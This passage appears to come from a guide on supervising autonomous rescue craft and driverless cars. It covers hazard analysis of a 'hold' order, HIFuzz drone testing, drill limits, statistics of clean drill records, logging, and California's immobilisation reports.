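Suppose an uncrewed rescue craft has orders to stay 10 metres from a swimmer, but the swimmer has drifted closer than that. The craft backs away at 1 metre per second, and the swimmer drifts after it at 0.5 metres per second. The supervisor wants the craft to stay nearby and orders "hold" when the gap reaches 6 metres.

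If the craft stays where it is, the swimmer reaches it in 12 seconds, and its propeller may be turning to keep it in place. Backing away to 10 metres first takes another eight seconds. The supervisor will see the craft moving after an order to hold and may think it has failed.

The table applies the four questions to this order.

| How the order could cause harm | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
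| Nobody gives it | The craft backs towards a second swimmer | Show the view behind the craft whenever it reverses |
| The supervisor gives it when holding is unsafe | The craft stays 6 metres away with its propeller turning | Stop the propeller and ask whether to continue withdrawing |
| It arrives at the wrong time | After a 20-second delay, the craft is backing away from someone else | Include the time and the person concerned, and query the order if either has changed |
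| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The swimmer drifts closer, or the craft resumes its old route | Keep measuring the gap, and require a release |

Johnson and colleagues could leave out the duration of an approval because approvals take effect at once, but the duration of a hold matters because a hold continues.

The question in the requirements model about how the robot should respond is harder to answer, because the right response depends on something the craft may not detect. Usually it should finish backing away and then wait. But if the swimmer is tangled in a rope trailing from the craft, backing away drags them a metre every second.

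The supervisor therefore needs two separate commands, "back off to 10 metres, then wait" and "stop now". If someone says only "hold", the craft should stop its propeller and ask which they mean. In calm water, a hull drifting slowly against a swimmer is much less dangerous than a turning propeller or a tightening rope, and the supervisor has about 12 seconds to answer.

### Testing for human mistakes with HIFuzz

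A hazard analysis covers only the hazards its writers think of. Software engineers look for other faults by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied or unexpected inputs to see which make it fail. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) applies fuzzing to a drone pilot's possible actions, such as changing the flight mode, moving the throttle or cutting the motors at a bad moment.

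One team's drone tests have three levels. At the first level, software supplies the pilot's inputs in a simulator. The team tested 700 of about 160,000 possible combinations of flight mode, stage of flight, throttle position, wind and other settings. They sorted the results into groups and picked 29 tests for the second level. There, one researcher set up the simulation and another used a real handheld controller, following prompts from a phone app. The third level uses real drones outdoors, after a separate safety assessment.

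Four reviewers judged 19 of the 29 second-level tests problematic. The team had deliberately picked odd cases, so this isn't a failure rate. The reviewers initially agreed on only 17 of the 29 and had to discuss the other 12, which is a good reason to define failure before a test begins.

In three of the tests, the pilot used the switch that cuts the motors. One drone landed immediately, as it should have. Another flew back to its launch point. The third crashed after the pilot's commands conflicted with the autopilot's.

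Chambers and colleagues sorted the problems into eight types. They hadn't anticipated the tug-of-war, or that a switch on the controller could put the drone into a mode where it no longer responded to the controller. Other types included drones changing mode without alerting the pilot, and pilots choosing a mode that didn't suit the stage of flight.

A rescue craft could have the same conflict if its standoff software kept backing it away while the supervisor kept ordering "hold". A simulator could test for this by sending "hold" at every moment of a withdrawal, with different drift speeds and link delays, and recording the smallest gap between the craft and the person in danger. Some runs should include a repeated order, or a conflicting one from a second person.

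Chambers and colleagues tested only their own drones and only the pilot's role, and had completed one outdoor test when they published. They also describe a take-off fault that appeared in about one in seven real take-offs but never in their simulator, so more simulation would not have revealed it.

### A drill with measurable limits

In a useful drill, the company sets limits beforehand that it could fail to meet. For the rescue craft, a floating dummy with a position tracker can stand in for the swimmer. Testing the conversation with the swimmer requires a separate run with a volunteer in the water, the craft moored, its propeller locked and recorded engine noise playing.

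The drill should test whichever supervisor is on duty, without warning, several hours into the shift and while they are looking after the usual number of other robots. Some of the rescuers should be people who have never seen the craft.

| Measure | How to measure it | Example limit | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | From a rescuer's call until someone who knows the robot's situation replies | 30 seconds | California's rule for driverless cars; the designer's choice for a boat or drone |
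| Time to describe the scene | From the alert until the supervisor's description is correct | 20 seconds | The designer |
| Time to a safe state | From the stop order until the craft and its propeller have stopped | 10 seconds | The designer, from braking and link delay |
| Closest distance | Smallest gap between the dummy and any part of the craft | 10 metres | The designer, from the standoff calculation |
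| Messages understood | Share that the listener repeats or acts on correctly | All safety instructions, and 9 in 10 of the rest | The designer |

The time to answer is the only measure for which a rule sets a number, and that rule applies to cars. IMO's Code asks for "ample time" to understand the situation, so a company has to decide how many seconds that means. The robot's limits are a good guide. If a drone has two minutes of battery left and needs 50 seconds to reach a safe landing place, the supervisor has 70 seconds to understand the scene, decide and get an order to the drone.

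An observer checks the description by asking the supervisor where the person is, what the robot is doing and what could hurt the person next. The observer stops timing only when all three answers are right. This is a better test than asking supervisors how aware they feel, which revealed little about the NASA drone pilots.

The company should look at the slowest result as well as the average, and count anyone who never responds as having failed. A good score on one measure shouldn't make up for a bad one on another, so a supervisor who answers in five seconds but then lets the craft come within 2 metres has still failed.

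### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a company runs 300 drills without a failure. If each drill has a probability *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance of getting no failures in *n* drills is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes the chance of *n* clean drills in a row 5%. For large *n* it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean drills, the failure rate could still be about 1%.

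| Drills without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 300 drills produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. At that rate, a craft that meets 1,000 swimmers a year would fail about ten times a year. A single failure in the 300 drills would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering it to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 drills without a failure, or more than four years at two drills a day.

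Even these figures are optimistic, because 300 drills with the same two supervisors on the same calm lake are not 300 independent trials. A software update also weakens the earlier evidence, because the robot is now slightly different.

Test mileage can also miss rare faults. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the maker of an ordinary driverless car must complete at least 50,000 test miles before applying to put it into public service. Even if a certain kind of collision never happens in those miles, it could still happen as often as once in about 17,000 miles. Cruise estimated that the fault behind its 2023 collision would cause a dangerous crash at most once in 10 million miles. At that rate, a 50,000-mile test would have had at most about a 0.5% chance of revealing the fault.

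A company can learn more from each drill by choosing the hardest cases from the hazard analysis and recording how far away the craft stopped, as well as whether it passed. Thirty drills in which the craft always stopped at least 14 metres away are more reassuring than thirty in which it stopped just outside the 10-metre limit.

### Starting with limited use

Some faults will appear only in real work, so the first real work should be limited. Under IMO's Code, a ship can start operating on a provisional certificate while full-scale tests continue, for a period and in an area that the national authority sets. The company must first have tested the individual systems, and the ship should have extra protection, such as being operated in a different way from the one planned for later.

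A rescue craft could start on one stretch of river, in daylight, with one supervisor per craft and a lifeguard nearby who has an independent stop button. Moving to two craft per supervisor should require new drills, because the old ones tested supervision of only one. In a similar example from the Code, adding a second ship to a remote centre approved for one may require a review of the approval.

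Mistakes will be common even when nothing dramatic happens. Murphy, Manzini and Peres studied logs from the first four days of drone flights after Hurricane Ian. They class four missions as terminal, and 27 of the other 30 showed evidence of human error. Many of those errors would probably have gone unnoticed if the crews had not kept detailed logs.

### What to log

Under the Code, logged data should be detailed enough to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including remote operation and automated decisions. The company should keep the data for at least 30 days, be able to protect and retrieve onboard data after an incident, and give it to investigators on request.

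Thirty days may be too short for a swimmer who comes out of hospital after six weeks and asks what happened. A company should lock the record whenever a robot has been near a casualty, and keep at least:

- the pictures and alerts that reached the supervisor's screen, with the time each appeared
- every order, with the times it was sent, received and carried out, and the reason for any refusal
- who held control
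- where the robot's software located each person, and how sure it was
- the conversation in both directions
- the link delay.

All the records need timestamps from the same clock. Accounts of the Austin shooting differ by 18 minutes on when the first emergency call came in, so they can't be used to measure a ten-second delay.

California defines a driverless car's data recorder as one that records the state of the sensors for 30 seconds before a collision. The definition doesn't cover what remote staff saw or the time after the collision, which is when the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian. Companies can record more, and an investigator would need those extra records to examine a supervisor's part in an incident.

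### California's immobilisation reports

Driverless car companies in California used to file "disengagement" reports, which counted the times a test vehicle left autonomous mode because of a failure or for safety. The California DMV dropped these in 2026, arguing that they included too many routine and precautionary interventions to reveal much about safety. Companies now have to report a test driver's intervention only when it responds to a system failure. The new reports are more focused, but they may omit cases where a driver takes over early because the car is heading towards a fire scene, even though its systems are working normally.

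Companies now also report immobilisations, both of cars being tested and of cars already in public service. According to the California State Assembly, an immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely. The report gives the length of the stop, what the company tried and the speed limit. It also records whether the car was interfering with an emergency scene, had stopped on rail tracks or was one of several cars from the same company that stopped together.

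The definition of immobilisation leaves out a car that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes and then drives on after advice from remote staff. Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco blackout, but at most about 64 could have counted, because Waymo says the cars drove on by themselves after the rest. The Waymos that held up ambulances at Sixth and Guadalupe in Austin probably wouldn't have counted either, since they moved once responders had contacted remote assistance.

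A better report would cover every stop that delays a rescuer, whatever the outcome. It would also include how long remote staff took to answer and how long they took to find a solution, neither of which the Assembly lists.

Another new report covers hard braking only by test vehicles on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, so it will not include most close encounters with people on slow city streets.

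### What companies keep private

An outsider can't fill in the drill table for any driverless car company. The companies withhold how often their cars ask for help and how much link delay they tolerate, and they don't appear to publish how long their remote staff take to understand a scene or how often the staff's answers are wrong.

Regulators may not see everything either. California requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. After comments on the draft rules, the DMV asked companies to describe how their evidence supports the case instead of submitting all of it, though it can request more. Companies have some reason to protect their software and camera footage, but much less reason to hide the number of drills they run, their slowest response and their closest approach to a dummy.

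### Reviewing an incident

Reviewers should begin with a single timeline of what the robot did, what the supervisor could see and what the rescuers were trying to do. They should then work out why each person's action seemed reasonable at the time. A finding of "operator error" is not enough, because the next operator will have the same controls.

In spring 2023, one of the drones that Chambers and colleagues were testing crossed its geofence, flew off course and climbed to 734 feet (224 metres), above the legal limit of 400 feet. The pilot had set the throttle slightly too high, hadn't specified what the drone should do at the boundary, lost track of where it was going and was slow to step in.

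The team looked for a cause in the design instead. They read 272 problem reports from their own project and chose two incidents, including this one, as starting points for the HIFuzz tests. The tests and the pilots' comments pointed to the take-off procedure. The drone would start only with the throttle fully down, but a pilot taking over in flight needed it in the middle. Pilots therefore had to move the throttle during take-off, often while watching several drones, and frequently left it slightly out of place.

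The team reprogrammed the drones to take off with the throttle already in the middle, rather than relying on a reminder, which would have given busy pilots one more thing to remember. They also added a warning for when the throttle isn't in the middle, and confirmed in a field test that the change worked.
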